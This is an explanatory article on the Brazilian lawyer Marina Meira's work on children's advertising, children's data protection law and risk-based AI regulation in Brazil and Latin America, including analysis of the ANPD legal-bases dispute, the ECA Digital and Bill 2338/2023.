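# Marina Meira: work on children's rights, data protection and AI governance in Brazil and Latin America

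## Legal training and early work on consumer and children's rights

Marina Meira is a Brazilian lawyer who works on data protection, children's rights online and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She is public policy coordinator at Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that has campaigned for human rights in digital settings across Latin America since 2005. *Memoria anual Derechos Digitales 2025* lists her in that post for 2025 (Wahnish, 2026), and Derechos Digitales (2026) gave her the same title in its 29 October 2026 announcement of its sessions at a regional internet governance forum.

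She came to that work from consumer law and children's rights. The fullest account of her early career is *Marina Meira*, an undated staff profile from her time at the research association Data Privacy Brasil. According to the profile, she took her law degree at the University of São Paulo and was on the legal teams of Idec, the Brazilian Institute for Consumer Protection, and Criança e Consumo (Children and Consumption), a programme of the children's rights non-profit Instituto Alana. When it was written, she was studying for a master's degree in scientific and cultural communication at Unicamp, the State University of Campinas, and taking a postgraduate course in digital law at UERJ, the State University of Rio de Janeiro.

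The profile gives no dates for any of this and leaves open whether Idec or Alana came first. A June 2022 e-book on public defenders, the state-paid lawyers who represent people unable to afford one, lists her as one of two general project coordinators at Data Privacy Brasil (Bioni, Mesquita and colleagues, 2022), so she had presumably left both legal teams by then. She had finished the master's by 28 January 2026, when the author note under Meira's *Dia Internacional da Proteção de Dados* (2026), an article for the legal news site JOTA, listed it as completed. Neither the note nor the profile gives the subject of her dissertation.

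### A campaign against advertising to children

Instituto Alana was founded in 1994 and has been funded by income from an endowment since 2013. In 2006 it set up Criança e Consumo, a programme to publicise and debate children's rights in the face of commercial pressure, according to a 2022 report by Alana, Data Privacy Brasil and the Argentine civil rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) that Meira co-wrote. Maria Mello of Alana told Brazil's Chamber of Deputies that the programme's aims included ending advertising aimed at children, protecting their data, and ending their commercial exploitation in every setting.

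Part of the programme's work is legal. Its lawyers write to prosecutors and regulators about particular companies, and a filing about LOL Surprise collectible dolls shows how they argue. Pedro Hartung, Livia Cattaruzzi Gerasimczuk and Ana Clara Klink de Melo signed it. Meira did not, so it is evidence of the office she worked in and not of her own views. Instituto Alana (2019) addressed the filing to the public prosecutor's office of the state of Espírito Santo, which had opened a preliminary inquiry into the toy company Candide. (The letter bears the date 21 February 2019, but its footnotes cite web pages that the lawyers consulted in February 2020, so the year is almost certainly a slip.)

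Candide had complained of an organised militancy against the toy industry and called Alana's complaint censorship and an attack on free enterprise. Alana's lawyers began their reply by distinguishing advertising *to* children from advertising *of* children's products. They wrote that a company may advertise a doll as much as it likes, as long as it addresses the adults who decide what the family buys. An advertisement for a car or a cleaning product also counts as advertising to children if it uses devices that attract them, and Alana had acted in such cases too.

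The next step in the argument rests on the Brazilian constitution. Article 170 protects free enterprise but makes consumer protection one of the principles that limit it. Article 227 requires family, society and the state to secure children's rights "with absolute priority", the phrase Brazilian lawyers use to refer to the rule. The Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA) of 1990, Brazil's main law on the rights of people under 18, repeats this duty and obliges everyone to prevent threats to those rights. Alana concluded that "society" includes advertisers, agencies and the media, and that companies therefore cannot leave securing children's rights entirely to parents.

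The filing is not quite consistent about how absolute the priority of children's rights is. Alana's lawyers first treat free expression and free enterprise as rights to be weighed against the rights of children. A few pages later they argue that article 227 is a rule and so cannot be weighed against commercial interests at all, and they quote the law professor Marcelo Gomes Sodré in support. Sodré also argues that even if child protection is only one principle among several, the constitution has already decided the outcome of the weighing by giving that principle absolute priority.

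The prohibition comes from consumer law, the field in which both Idec and Alana work. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 requires that consumers be able to recognise an advertisement easily and immediately. It also classes as abusive, and therefore illegal, any advertising that takes advantage of a child's poor judgement and lack of experience. Alana reads the second provision as a ban on all advertising directed at children under 12, because it considers children of that age always vulnerable in this way. It supports this reading with a 2014 resolution of Conanda, the national council for the rights of children and adolescents, which set out criteria for identifying such advertising.

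This is the weaker part of the case. Alana acknowledged a dispute over whether the resolution was constitutional and whether it bound anyone. In reply, it cited a Superior Court of Justice ruling about a municipal council whose resolution bound the city government. That ruling gives little support for the claim that a resolution can bind a toy company.

According to the filing, two sisters, aged seven and eight, opened toys on camera in "unboxing" videos on a YouTube channel. In December 2019 their Instagram account invited followers to watch a new video about the dolls, with the hashtag "advertising", the words "sponsored video" and a tag for Candide. The YouTube video had no such notice. The brand's own Brazilian channel, with more than 300,000 subscribers, followed two girls who lived in a world of dolls, and a commercial on children's television included the question "Which one do you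 want?" Alana wanted the prosecutors to examine and curb these strategies and to secure compensation for the collective harm.

### From the message to the data

The complaint against Candide concerned whom the messages addressed and whether a child could recognise them as advertising. Online, advertisers can also use microtargeting, in which a platform records what a child watches and searches for, infers the child's interests, and sells advertisers the chance to reach the users most likely to respond. A campaign focused only on the content of advertisements would miss how the advertiser had selected the child.

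Criança e Consumo gives a similar reason for its change of scope. According to the account published by ADC, Data Privacy Brasil and Instituto Alana, the programme took up children's digital rights, especially privacy and data, because surveillance turns children's data into valuable commercial assets at the expense of their development and autonomy. In a 2021 submission to the data protection regulator, Instituto Alana likewise paired the protection of children's data with their protection from all forms of commercial exploitation online.

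In the same year, Meira co-wrote a chapter making this argument with Isabella Henriques, Alana's executive director, and Hartung, who had signed the Candide filing. The chapter, on the prohibition of microtargeted advertising to children and adolescents, appeared in *Privacidade e Proteção de Dados de Crianças e Adolescentes* (2021), a collection from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). In its title, the three lawyers call the use of personal data to exploit the young commercially an *abusividade* (abusiveness), applying to data handling the vocabulary of the Consumer Defence Code that Alana had used against the doll commercials. The chapter does not show which parts of the reasoning were Meira's.

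Few people worked on the subject. Rafael Zanatta, Jonas Valente and Júlia Mendonça wrote another chapter of the book, on abusive and excessive processing of children's data. Zanatta was a director of Data Privacy Brasil when Meira coordinated projects there. Mendonça and Meira co-wrote an article on the legal protection of children's data, which Data Privacy Brasil (2022) cited in a submission to the regulator.

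Meira was also a member of the children's rights committee of the São Paulo section of the Brazilian Bar Association. On the committee, she coordinated the Working Group for the Defense of Children and Adolescents in the Digital Environment. She held this role while working at Data Privacy Brasil, according to the organization's profile of her.

### The law on children's data

The best interests of the child is the oldest idea in the handful of texts that lawyers in this field argue from. The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes those interests a primary consideration in every action concerning children by courts, authorities, legislatures and welfare institutions. Brazil brought the convention into its law by decree in 1990. Unlike absolute priority, which settles whose claim comes first, the principle concerns what would be good for the child in a particular case.

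The convention does not define the term. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child tried to do so in 2013, and ADC, Data Privacy Brasil and Instituto Alana summarise the result, which has three layers:

- It is a right, which a child can invoke in court.
- It is a principle of interpretation. If a law allows two readings, the one that serves the child better must prevail.
- It is a rule of procedure. Whoever takes a decision that affects children must first assess its likely effects on them, and must be able to show how they weighed those effects.

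From the third layer the three organisations infer that anyone who processes children's data should prepare a data protection impact report.

Best interests entered Brazilian data law through article 14 of the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018. The article requires that any processing of the personal data of children and adolescents be in their best interest. A report by a working group of the CNPD, the national data protection council, describes it as the only article that deals specifically with their rights. In *Entidade da sociedade civil com atuação comprovada em proteção de dados pessoais*, Instituto Alana says it argued for special criteria for children's data while Congress was considering the bill, and that article 14 was the result. Alana wrote this to support Henriques's candidacy for a seat on the CNPD, which gave it an incentive to emphasize its own role. Henriques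 later coordinated the council's working group on children's data, and Mendonça was among the Alana staff who assisted.

Article 14 left room for dispute about legal bases, the grounds on which a data protection law allows an organisation to process personal data. In December 2022, Data Privacy Brasil argued that the right grounds for children's data were those in article 11, which lists the grounds for sensitive data such as health records. It applied the second layer of best interests, reasoning that the law was open to more than one reading and that this one best protected people under 18. The submission uses an article by Meira and Mendonça, but the position is the organisation's and not necessarily Meira's.

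These submissions went to the ANPD, which oversees compliance with the LGPD. It was the National Data Protection Authority until a 2025 provisional measure turned it into an agency. Meira expected the change to strengthen it but noted that it was still short of money and staff. Alana has also brought cases to the ANPD, in addition to submitting opinions. When the regulator inspected TikTok, Instituto Alana (2024) intervened as an interested third party, relying on children's best interests and a general duty of care towards them.

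Since 17 March 2026, Brazil has also had the ECA Digital (Law 15.211 of 2025), which sets duties for digital services that people under 18 are likely to use. In their official guide, *Perguntas e respostas sobre o ECA Digital* (2026), the regulator (ANPD), the justice ministry (MJSP) and the presidency's communications office (Secom) present the law as an update of child protection for the digital environment and stress shared responsibility. Alana had drawn the same idea from article 227 in its case against Candide.

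The last of the texts is the UN committee's General Comment No. 25, of 2021, which applies the Convention on the Rights of the Child to the digital environment. A general comment is the committee's interpretation of the treaty and adds no new obligations, so its effect in a country depends a good deal on whether lawyers and officials there use it. Through Criança e Consumo, Instituto Alana sent the committee material for the drafting, focusing mainly on commercial exploitation. It later translated the comment into Portuguese and, with the São Paulo state prosecutors, produced an annotated edition for lawyers and public bodies. Meira and her co-authors gave the comment its own chapter in the 2022 report.

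## The 2022 report on children's data in Brazil and Argentina

*Dados e direitos da infância e adolescência no ambiente digital* (Data and the rights of children and adolescents in the digital environment) followed a year-long study group run by ADC, Data Privacy Brasil and Instituto Alana. Meira wrote it with Eduardo Ferreyra, Isabella Henriques, João Francisco Coelho, Júlia Mendonça, Maria Mello, Rafael Zanatta, Sara Soubelet and Thaís Rugolo. They signed the whole text jointly, without separate chapter credits, so none of its arguments can be attributed to Meira alone.

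They begin with how many children are online. In 2020, 94% of Brazilians aged 10 to 17 used the internet. Argentine children got access to a mobile phone at about nine on average, earlier than anywhere else in the region. The authors then borrow a list of risks from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries:

- Content risks come from material that any user can see, such as hate speech or disinformation.
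- Conduct risks arise when children behave towards their peers in ways that hurt others or leave themselves exposed.
- Contact risks arise from encounters, for example with someone who means the child harm.
- Consumer risks come from treating the child as a customer. They include digital marketing, commercial profiling and financial loss.

The OECD adds privacy, health and advanced technologies such as AI as risks that cut across the list. The authors focus on consumer risks because they think the internet's main business model produces them.

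### Four principles in two legal systems

The longest chapter sets out four principles of children's rights law and looks for each of them in Brazil and Argentina.

| Principle | Brazil | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Neither the constitution nor the ECA names it, though many jurists read it into article 227. The LGPD does name it. | The UN convention has had constitutional rank since 1994. A 2005 law defines the principle and lists six criteria for applying it. |
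| Integral protection: children hold all human rights, plus special ones because they are still developing | The 1988 constitution and the ECA impose duties on the state, families and society, including companies. | The 2005 law created a protection system, mainly with health, education and family support in mind. |
| Absolute priority | A constitutional rule | A duty on public policy. Children's rights also come first when they collide with the interests of adults or companies. |
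| Progressive autonomy: children decide more for themselves as they mature | The law makes little use of it. | Under the 2015 civil code, minors may act for themselves once they are old and mature enough. |

The countries differ most on autonomy, which affects who can consent to the use of a teenager's data. Brazil's LGPD requires a parent's consent only for children, whom the ECA defines as people under 12. The Civil Code, however, treats everyone under 16 as unable to perform legal acts, which would give parents a say over 12- to 15-year-olds as well. The report argues for a reading that gives teenagers some autonomy, so that a girl looking for sex education or for help against domestic violence would not need her parents' permission.

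Argentina's data protection law of 2000 has no rule on children. In 2019 the country's regulator let minors consent according to their maturity but gave no criteria for judging it. The report suggests borrowing from medical law, under which people aged 13 to 16 decide for themselves about non-invasive treatment.

Much of the report's argument on Argentina extends Supreme Court rulings about publicity in family disputes to data collection by platforms. The report acknowledges that no Argentine court had yet applied the best interests principle to such collection. It finds no reason to exclude the digital economy from these principles, a position that is plausible but untested.

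### Why the authors distrust consent

Microtargeting pays for most free apps, so platforms profit from keeping people online. The longer users stay, the more data the platform collects and the more advertising it can show. The platform can also predict what someone will do next by combining the data users supply with data from cookies and location tracking.

According to the report, this affects children more than adults because children are still experimenting and are easier to influence. Companies also start collecting data on them earlier in life, so the profiles become more precise. Many platforms officially exclude children and therefore do not adapt the service to them. Yet these platforms do little to keep children out, and they use autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications to hold their attention.

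The long-term harm is the least certain part of the 2022 report. It acknowledges that nobody knows how these records will affect the children's adult lives, and infers the danger from the present use of personal data in decisions on jobs, student loans and health insurance. It also carelessly concludes from a European consumer organisation's report that TikTok's real audience consists of children under 13. In the Brazilian survey it cites, 46% of 10- to 17-year-olds used TikTok, and many of them must have been teenagers.

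They argue that asking for permission does not solve the problem. Platforms use standard contracts that users must accept in full. Few people change the default settings, and no setting turns off the advertising model. People also need these services for study, work and friendship, so they are hardly free to refuse. Children cannot be expected to understand terms that confuse adults.

Their other objection, which would hold even if everyone read the terms, is that profiling depends on data about large populations. A platform can guess what one ten-year-old likes from the behaviour of other ten-year-olds, so a single family's refusal changes little. A decision about a group can harm all its members, even if the company has anonymised the data. The authors conclude that the law must protect children's data collectively, much as it protects consumers. They also argue that article 14 of the LGPD,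 as it stood in 2022, already prohibited the use of children's data for targeted advertising, because commercial exploitation can never be in a child's best interest.

In Brazil, public bodies and associations can bring a "public civil action" for an indefinite group of people, and the LGPD allows collective claims. But the report's examples of lawsuits over children's data had to come from richer countries. In 2020 Hector Balderas, the attorney general of New Mexico, sued Google over the products it supplied to the state's schools. He alleged that Google had used them to collect pupils' locations, browsing histories, YouTube viewing and voice recordings without their parents' permission, in breach of the US law on children's online privacy. The trial court rejected the claim because Google's privacy policy had disclosed that it might use the data to improve its services.

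The report presents the suit as an example of harm to a whole group, but does not discuss a limit that the case also shows. Balderas sued on behalf of the state's children, yet the court decided the case on what a notice had told individual users. A collective lawsuit achieves little if the rule behind it still depends on disclosure, so the bans the report proposes matter more than the litigation.

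### An agenda for Latin America

The proposals are based on conditions in the region. Most children there go online by phone, and many have "zero-rating" plans, under which a few apps keep working after the data allowance runs out. Those apps generally make their money from personal data. According to the report, global companies also protect children less in countries whose courts and legislatures demand less.

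Their main proposals are these:

- Governments should treat General Comment No. 25 as binding and back it with national rules, monitoring and fines. The comment asks states to ban commercial profiling of children of any age, including profiles built from group data.
- Prosecutors and civil society should make more use of collective actions.
- Latin America's data protection authorities should set up a common forum with specialists and civil society. Children should take part in the work in ways that suit them.
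- Companies should carry out human rights due diligence. They would identify the risks of their services to children, publish what they are doing about them, and repair any harm.
- Digital rights groups and children's rights groups should work together, since each tends to neglect the other's subject.

The report also proposes monitoring "high-risk activities", but it never defines high risk and discusses only two examples: the digital platforms that schools adopted in a hurry during the pandemic, and facial recognition in public places. It calls for countries of the Global South to monitor state surveillance jointly and to adopt open-source software that avoids mass data collection. It also calls for a complete ban on facial recognition for surveillance. It suggests pursuing the ban through public campaigns, such as ADC's #ConMiCaraNo ("not with my face"), but offers no draft legislation.

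The part of the report closest to AI policy is about facial recognition. The city of Buenos Aires compared the faces of people in and around metro stations with a national list of people wanted for arrest. Human Rights Watch found data on more than 166 people under 18 in the lists published up to May 2020, but the city's justice and security ministry denied that there were any. According to the report, these systems make more mistakes with children because developers often train them on adult faces and a child's face soon stops matching the reference photograph.

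Elsewhere, the report mentions AI only in passing, as a technology that enables mass profiling and as a privacy risk in connected devices. It proposes no rules for AI systems as such. Data Privacy Brasil had been more specific in its comments on the draft of General Comment No. 25, asking states to audit automated profiling of children.

### The dispute over legal bases

In September 2022 the ANPD opened a consultation on the legal bases for processing children's data. Some of the same people replied in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuição à Tomada de Subsídios sobre Tratamento de Dados de Crianças* (2022), which reuses much of the report's text on legal principles. Meira is one of its five signatories, so the position is hers as well as her employer's. She signed both as projects coordinator at Data Privacy Brasil and as coordinator of the bar association's working group. Mendonça, Henriques,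 Rugolo and Pedro Martins, of Data Privacy Brasil's teaching arm, signed with her. (The document has no date. Data Privacy Brasil later placed it in December 2022, although the law firm BMA had given 7 November as the extended deadline.)

The dispute comes from the wording of article 14. After the best-interest requirement, it requires a parent's specific consent for processing children's data, with exceptions for contacting the parents and for protecting the child. It leaves open whether the LGPD's two general lists of legal grounds also apply. The list in article 7, for ordinary data, includes the performance of a contract, credit protection and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party. The list in article 11, for sensitive data, omits these three.

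The wording supports those who accept only parental consent for under-12s, because the exceptions would have little purpose if a company could simply choose another ground. The legislative history also supports this reading. In *Voto nº 12/2023/DIR/AS/ANPD*, his opinion for the regulator's board, Sabbat (2023) acknowledged that the congressional committee on the bill had read it the same way.

He objected that, because consent has to be free, parents could refuse to let a school process their child's data, and the child would then be unable to enrol. The same could happen with health care and public programmes. He also doubted that consent gives much control to parents who face constant requests and know far less than the companies do. Meira and her co-signatories also rejected the consent-only reading.

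They wanted only the legal bases in article 11 of the LGPD, which covers sensitive data, to apply to children's data. They argued by analogy that the LGPD sets stricter conditions where people are especially vulnerable, and that Brazilian law presumes that children are. They did not claim that children's data are sensitive data. The ANPD had itself grouped the two together twice in 2022, in its rules for small businesses and in its draft rules on penalties.

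The report's best argument is that companies should not rely on legitimate interests to process children's data. That ground requires a company to weigh its own interest against the rights of the person whose data it uses, but Article 14 permits processing only in the child's best interest, so there is nothing to weigh. If the company's interest coincides with the child's, the company can rely on another legal ground.

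The ANPD's preliminary study had given the counterexample of a school that records pupils' use of its wi-fi to block certain pages. The signatories replied that the exception for protecting the child covers this, along with security cameras, fraud checks and age verification. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the exception mentions only children, not adolescents, and forbids passing the data to a third party without parental consent. A school that hires an outside firm to run its network would have difficulty relying on the exception without that consent.

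They also cited Instagram, which had made the contact details of business accounts public, including accounts held by children. Its owner, Meta, relied on contract and legitimate interests as legal grounds. European regulators rejected both and fined the company 405 million euros in 2022. The case can support either side. The regulators ruled against Meta under a law that allows legitimate interests for children's data, so the balancing test worked. But the practice had gone on for more than three years, and the signatories argued that a late fine cannot undo damage to a child's development.

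The regulator received 78 contributions. Sabbat recommended the widest reading, under which a company may use any ground in article 7 or article 11 as long as the child's best interests prevail. He rejected the analogy, arguing that the LGPD's list of sensitive data is exhaustive and covers kinds of data, not kinds of people, so the ANPD could not add to it. This does not address the signatories' argument, since they had said expressly that they were not asking for an addition. He also quoted a staff finding that critics of the wide reading had raised risks but no legal limits. That finding is hard to reconcile with the signatories' submission, which discusses the conflict between legitimate interests and article 14 at length.

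He was more convincing on the practical side. A ban in advance could block some uses of data that serve a child, and the regulator can still restrict particular uses when it needs to.

ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo do Conselho Diretor nº 11/2023* (2023) records four votes for his position and none against, in voting that closed on 22 May 2023. The decision binds only the ANPD. Instituto Alana (2023) criticised it in September 2023 for allowing legitimate interests as a legal ground. The ANPD later published guidance on that ground and in June 2024 opened a broader consultation on children's data, as Data Privacy Brasil's *Tomada de Subsídios em Direitos de Crianças* (2024) recounts.

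Meira and her co-signatories had asked from the start for a broader rule requiring every company to document how its data processing serves the child, whatever legal basis it relies on. They thought this duty mattered more than the choice of legal basis.

### What became law

The ECA Digital has made much of this dispute irrelevant to targeted advertising, because no legal basis can justify a practice that the law forbids. Companies may not profile children or adolescents to target commercial advertising at them, or use emotional analysis or virtual or augmented reality for that purpose. The ban also covers profiles built from group data, which were a concern in the 2022 report. The law also requires protective default privacy settings, risk assessments, and impact reports on companies' use of children's data.

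There is no evidence that the report influenced Congress. The advertising bans closely follow General Comment No. 25, which was available to everyone working on the subject. The bill dated from 2022, but Congress passed it only in August 2025, after a video by the influencer Felca about the sexualisation of children online drew more than 50 million views in under two weeks.

The law omits several of the 2022 proposals. It does not ban facial recognition in public places, and a national law could not create the proposed regional forum of regulators. It also does not prohibit all advertising to children, so Instituto Alana still has to rely on the Consumer Defence Code to argue that all such advertising is illegal.

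The authors wanted teenagers to be able to look for help on their own, but the law requires social networks to link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. This doesn't mean a parent must approve every search, but a 15-year-old who is afraid of someone at home may not see much difference.

The ANPD enforces the ECA Digital and can issue warnings and fines of up to 50 million reais per infringement, but only a court can suspend or ban a service. Two decrees of 20 May 2026 added a duty of care for online services to the regulations under the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. The first theme in the ANPD's draft regulatory agenda for 2027–2028 is children's rights and a safe digital environment, and the first task listed there is to define how far that duty of care extends.

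## Data Privacy Brasil and the debate on risk-based AI regulation

*Entre a visibilidade e a exclusão* (Bioni, Garrote and colleagues, 2022) lists Meira and Mariana Rielli as Data Privacy Brasil's general project coordinators in June 2022. On 26 June 2023, the organisation described Meira in English as its Head of Projects, probably a translation of the same title. A technical note from late 2023, which discusses a US executive order of 30 October, lists her as a researcher, Rielli as a director and four other people as coordinators. Meira's title therefore changed in the second half of 2023, but it is unclear whether she had changed jobs or the organisation had rearranged its staff. By 2025 she had left and was at Derechos Digitales.

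She also coordinated the project on accountability and digital civil identity, according to her Data Privacy Brasil profile. The project began in June 2021 with funding from the Open Society Foundations and studied how Brazil identifies its citizens online. A 2017 law created a national identity database by combining the electoral court's fingerprints and other biometric records with civil registries. Since 2021 the federal government has used that database to check who is logging in to gov.br, its website for public services. Meira wrote the project's main paper with Bruno Bioni, Marina Garrote and Nathan Paschoalini. The English edition, *Between Visibility and Exclusion* (Bioni, Garrote et al., 2022), argues that poor Brazilians have to be visible to the state to claim benefits, and that this visibility exposes them to surveillance. A faulty record can also shut them out. Nine million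 voters had some problem with biometric identification at the 2018 elections. Children are particularly at risk of exclusion because they are not in the electoral and driving-licence databases and may be unable to reach the highest login level.

Meira and her co-authors wanted the government to carry out and publish a data protection impact assessment. They saw it as a living document about people's rights, not just proof of compliance. They cited Kenya, where the High Court confirmed in October 2021 that the government needed such an assessment before introducing its digital identity system. Participants in the Brazilian debate on AI have applied the same tool to automated decisions.

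### A statement to the UN on AI in schools

Meira seems to have given no interviews or testimony in Congress, and written no articles, on AI regulation during her years at Data Privacy Brasil. The one exception is a short statement of 26 June 2023, which she delivered for the organisation at UN briefings on Brazil. The briefings preceded a review by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Data Privacy Brasil published the text as its own oral contribution, so it may show only what she was willing to say in public for her employer.

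She described two practices that in her view violated children's right to privacy under article 17 of the covenant. Schools across the country were adopting AI tools without first assessing the risks or considering that children are still developing. These tools often need a lot of personal data, and their biases can lead to discrimination. Public authorities were also buying educational technology based on price, without checking whether it protected pupils and teachers. Companies benefited from a reading of procurement law that treated them as if they made no profit from pupils' data.

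She asked the committee to press Brazil to regulate educational technology, follow formal procurement procedures and train teachers and officials in data protection. She also wanted an AI law that paid special attention to any operation involving children's data and made the systems used in schools more transparent and open to audit.

Privacy International, Data Privacy Brasil and InternetLab give the evidence in a longer joint submission, *Implementação do PIDCP no Brasil* (2023), which names no individual authors. It explains the point about procurement. A company can supply software to a school system free of charge under a cooperation agreement, which Brazilian law allows only if no resources change hands. The three organisations argue that pupils' data are a resource, since the company can earn money from the data. They cite a ruling of the Superior Court of Justice that a free service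 can still create a consumer relationship, because the supplier gains indirectly. Anyone who had worked at Idec would have been familiar with this argument.

The submission mentions AI software that recommends lessons based on test results and AI software that marks essays without a teacher. It also describes a trial in the state of Paraná of a system meant to search school security camera footage for "unusual behaviour" and alert the authorities. The organisations warn that such systems could deepen inequalities in education. They want independent auditors to be able to examine the systems, and Data Privacy Brasil was at the time designing a form of audit in which pupils, families and teachers would take part.

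The strongest evidence concerns facial recognition. InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, identified fifteen places where public schools had adopted it or were testing it, mostly to record attendance. None reported studying the effects on human rights or the risk of discrimination beforehand, and only two indicated any participation by civil society. One municipality acknowledged that the system had sometimes recorded a pupil's attendance wrongly. These findings support Meira's claim about missing risk assessments for facial recognition. The submission describes plausible risks from essay marking and recommended lessons but offers no comparable survey of them, so her statement that AI tools were spreading without "any" prior assessment goes further than the evidence.

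In Paraná, an algorithm now generates most school attendance records, according to Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*. Errors can cost a family money, because the welfare programme Bolsa Família depends partly on children going to school. The software comes from Innovatrics, a Slovak company, although courts and regulators in the European Union have blocked comparable uses in schools several times. The issue has since reached Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD. In *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition*, Ramiro (2026) treats it as a test for the agency. Data Privacy Brasil has also continued to work on the subject without Meira. In June 2026, Rodrigues, Mendonça and Nóvoa (2026) answered a French embassy questionnaire on AI and children in *Contribuições da Data Privacy Brasil para Embaixada da França*.

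### The 2023 technical note

When Meira spoke, Brazil had no general law on AI, but Congress had been considering bills for several years. The Chamber of Deputies approved one of them, Bill 21/2020, in September 2021. The bill consisted mostly of principles and left industries to regulate themselves. Academics and civil society groups objected that the deputies had rushed it. In February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement. The commission worked for 240 days, heard more than 90 people and published a report of over 900 pages that included a draft law of 45 articles. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

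*Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), a guide to the choices before Congress, is Data Privacy Brasil's fullest contribution from this period. It compares five Brazilian bills with laws, drafts and guidelines from the European Union, the United States, Canada, Chile, China and several international organisations. Meira is named only in the organisation's staff list, and the positions in the guide are those of Bioni, Garrote and Guedes. They clearly prefer Bill 2338/2023, and Bioni had sat on the commission that drafted it.

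Under risk-based regulation, the companies and public bodies responsible for an AI system have more legal duties the more harm it could do. Bioni and colleagues describe this as a pyramid. Systems at the base carry few duties, those in the middle are lawful only if the organisations responsible meet a list of obligations, and uses at the top are banned because their risks outweigh their benefits. They argue that broad labels such as "high risk" are not enough and that a law also needs criteria for applying them, such as the context, the degree of automation, the amount of data and the possible effect on people. A regulator can then use those criteria to add new uses to the risk categories without waiting for Congress.

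The pyramid leaves open who measures the risk. The authors take four models from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski:

- Officials calculate the probability and severity of harm and permit whatever falls below an acceptable level, as US agencies did for health and safety from the 1960s.
- The body behind a project must assess its risks in advance and publish the result for discussion, as under US environmental law.
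- A regulator surveys risks across the economy and concentrates its resources on the worst, an approach that began in the United Kingdom.
- Companies manage the risks themselves.

They favor public scrutiny and point to Brazilian environmental law, which gives citizens' groups seats on councils and lets people speak at hearings on impact studies. This is a good precedent but harder to follow than they suggest. Unlike people who live beside a proposed dam, who know it will affect them, next year's applicants to a school do not know that an algorithm will rank them.

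An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and how those responsible will reduce the harm. The authors want at least one version of each assessment to be public, and they want the people the system may affect, especially vulnerable groups, to take part. They also want assessments to look beyond individual rights, and they criticise the bill for not expressly including collective interests such as work and the environment.

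Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is hard to fit into this approach because risk depends on the use, and the same model can write a lesson plan or a fraudulent letter. The paper argues that such systems can still be regulated. It suggests requiring developers to consider reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones. The law could also divide duties among the companies in the supply chain, so that the developer of a model and the firm that builds a school product on it are each responsible for their own part.

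They also warn against copying European law, arguing that Brazil's problems differ and that its poorest citizens have the most to gain or lose from automated public services. They credit Bill 2338/2023 with taking its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, giving vulnerable groups a part in assessing risks, and setting special rules for the public sector. But they found the bill too reactive because it lacked a public policy programme like those in Brazil's internet and data protection laws. Their comparison is of limited help in deciding what would suit Brazil because most of the foreign texts come from rich countries. They acknowledge this and explain that those proposals were getting the most coverage in the Brazilian press.

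### How the bill would treat a school admissions system

The Senate passed an amended version of Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill had not become law as of December 2026.

The bill has two named risk categories, excessive and high, and lighter duties for all other systems. Some rights apply at every level. The 2023 text bans systems that exploit age-related weaknesses to induce harmful behaviour, and it makes the effect on a vulnerable group one of the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. The Senate added a ban on systems that make it possible to produce material depicting the sexual abuse of children.

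Suppose that a state education department buys software to mark entrance essays and rank the applicants to a technical school. Under the 2023 text, matters would go roughly like this:

1. The supplier classifies the software before selling it. Ranking applicants is not on the list of banned uses, but the bill names both admission to educational institutions and the assessment of students as high-risk uses. A supplier cannot escape the category by showing that the software is accurate.
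2. The supplier and the department document how the system works, keep automatic records of its operation, test its reliability and take measures against discriminatory bias. They also make sure that the people supervising it understand its results and can override them. As a public body, the department has to consult the public before using the system.
3. They carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. For this software it would have to consider, for example, whether the system gives lower marks to essays in regional varieties of Portuguese, how many applicants that could affect, and what would correct it. The conclusions become public, and the assessment continues while the system is in use.
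4. An applicant whom the software ranks too low for a place can ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review.

The third step would require the kind of prior study that all fifteen facial recognition projects lacked. It would also provide much of what Meira asked for at the UN, although her statement did not mention the bill.

The Senate's version is narrower on this point, covering only systems that are a determining factor in admission or in assessments that decide a student's progress. A school could therefore argue that the teacher makes the decision and the software only advises, even if the teacher nearly always accepts the software's mark. The regulator would have to look at how teachers use the software in practice.

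### Children's protection and the cost to innovation

Instituto Alana has asked the deputies to keep the bill's commitment to the integral protection of children, again relying on article 227 of the constitution. It also wants the law to prevent double standards in how children are treated. As an example of the danger, it pointed to pornographic deepfakes in schools, after fake nude images circulated in Itararé, in the state of São Paulo, in 2024. Alana also presented the opportunities that AI offers children, so it is arguing for conditions on the technology rather than for keeping children away from it.

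Critics who worry about innovation have a serious argument against the high-risk list. Its duties apply before anyone has shown that a particular product does harm. Documentation, testing and impact assessments cost about the same however many customers a company has, so they would burden a small Brazilian firm far more than Google. Some small firms might leave the education market to the foreign companies whose use of pupils' data worries Alana and Data Privacy Brasil.

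Supporters of the bill reply that it requires little of most systems. Bioni and colleagues argue that scaling duties to risk avoids an excessive burden, and that Congress is really choosing what type of innovation it wants. CDR, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, made a similar argument in a July 2024 open letter, as reported in Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The coalition called for minimum rules, denied that they would impede development, and suggested that they could make Brazil a pioneer in responsible technology. It also accused technology companies of delaying the vote with last-minute amendments and with trips and private events for senators.

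This is a good answer for the many products that would never reach the high-risk category. It is weaker for a small company that sells admissions software, which would bear the full cost. A better defence of the bill in that case is that a fourteen-year-old applicant cannot choose another algorithm and may lose a school place if it ranks her wrongly. Congress could still reduce the burden while keeping student admissions on the high-risk list, for example by publishing standard methods for impact assessments or giving small suppliers technical help.

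## Public policy work at Derechos Digitales

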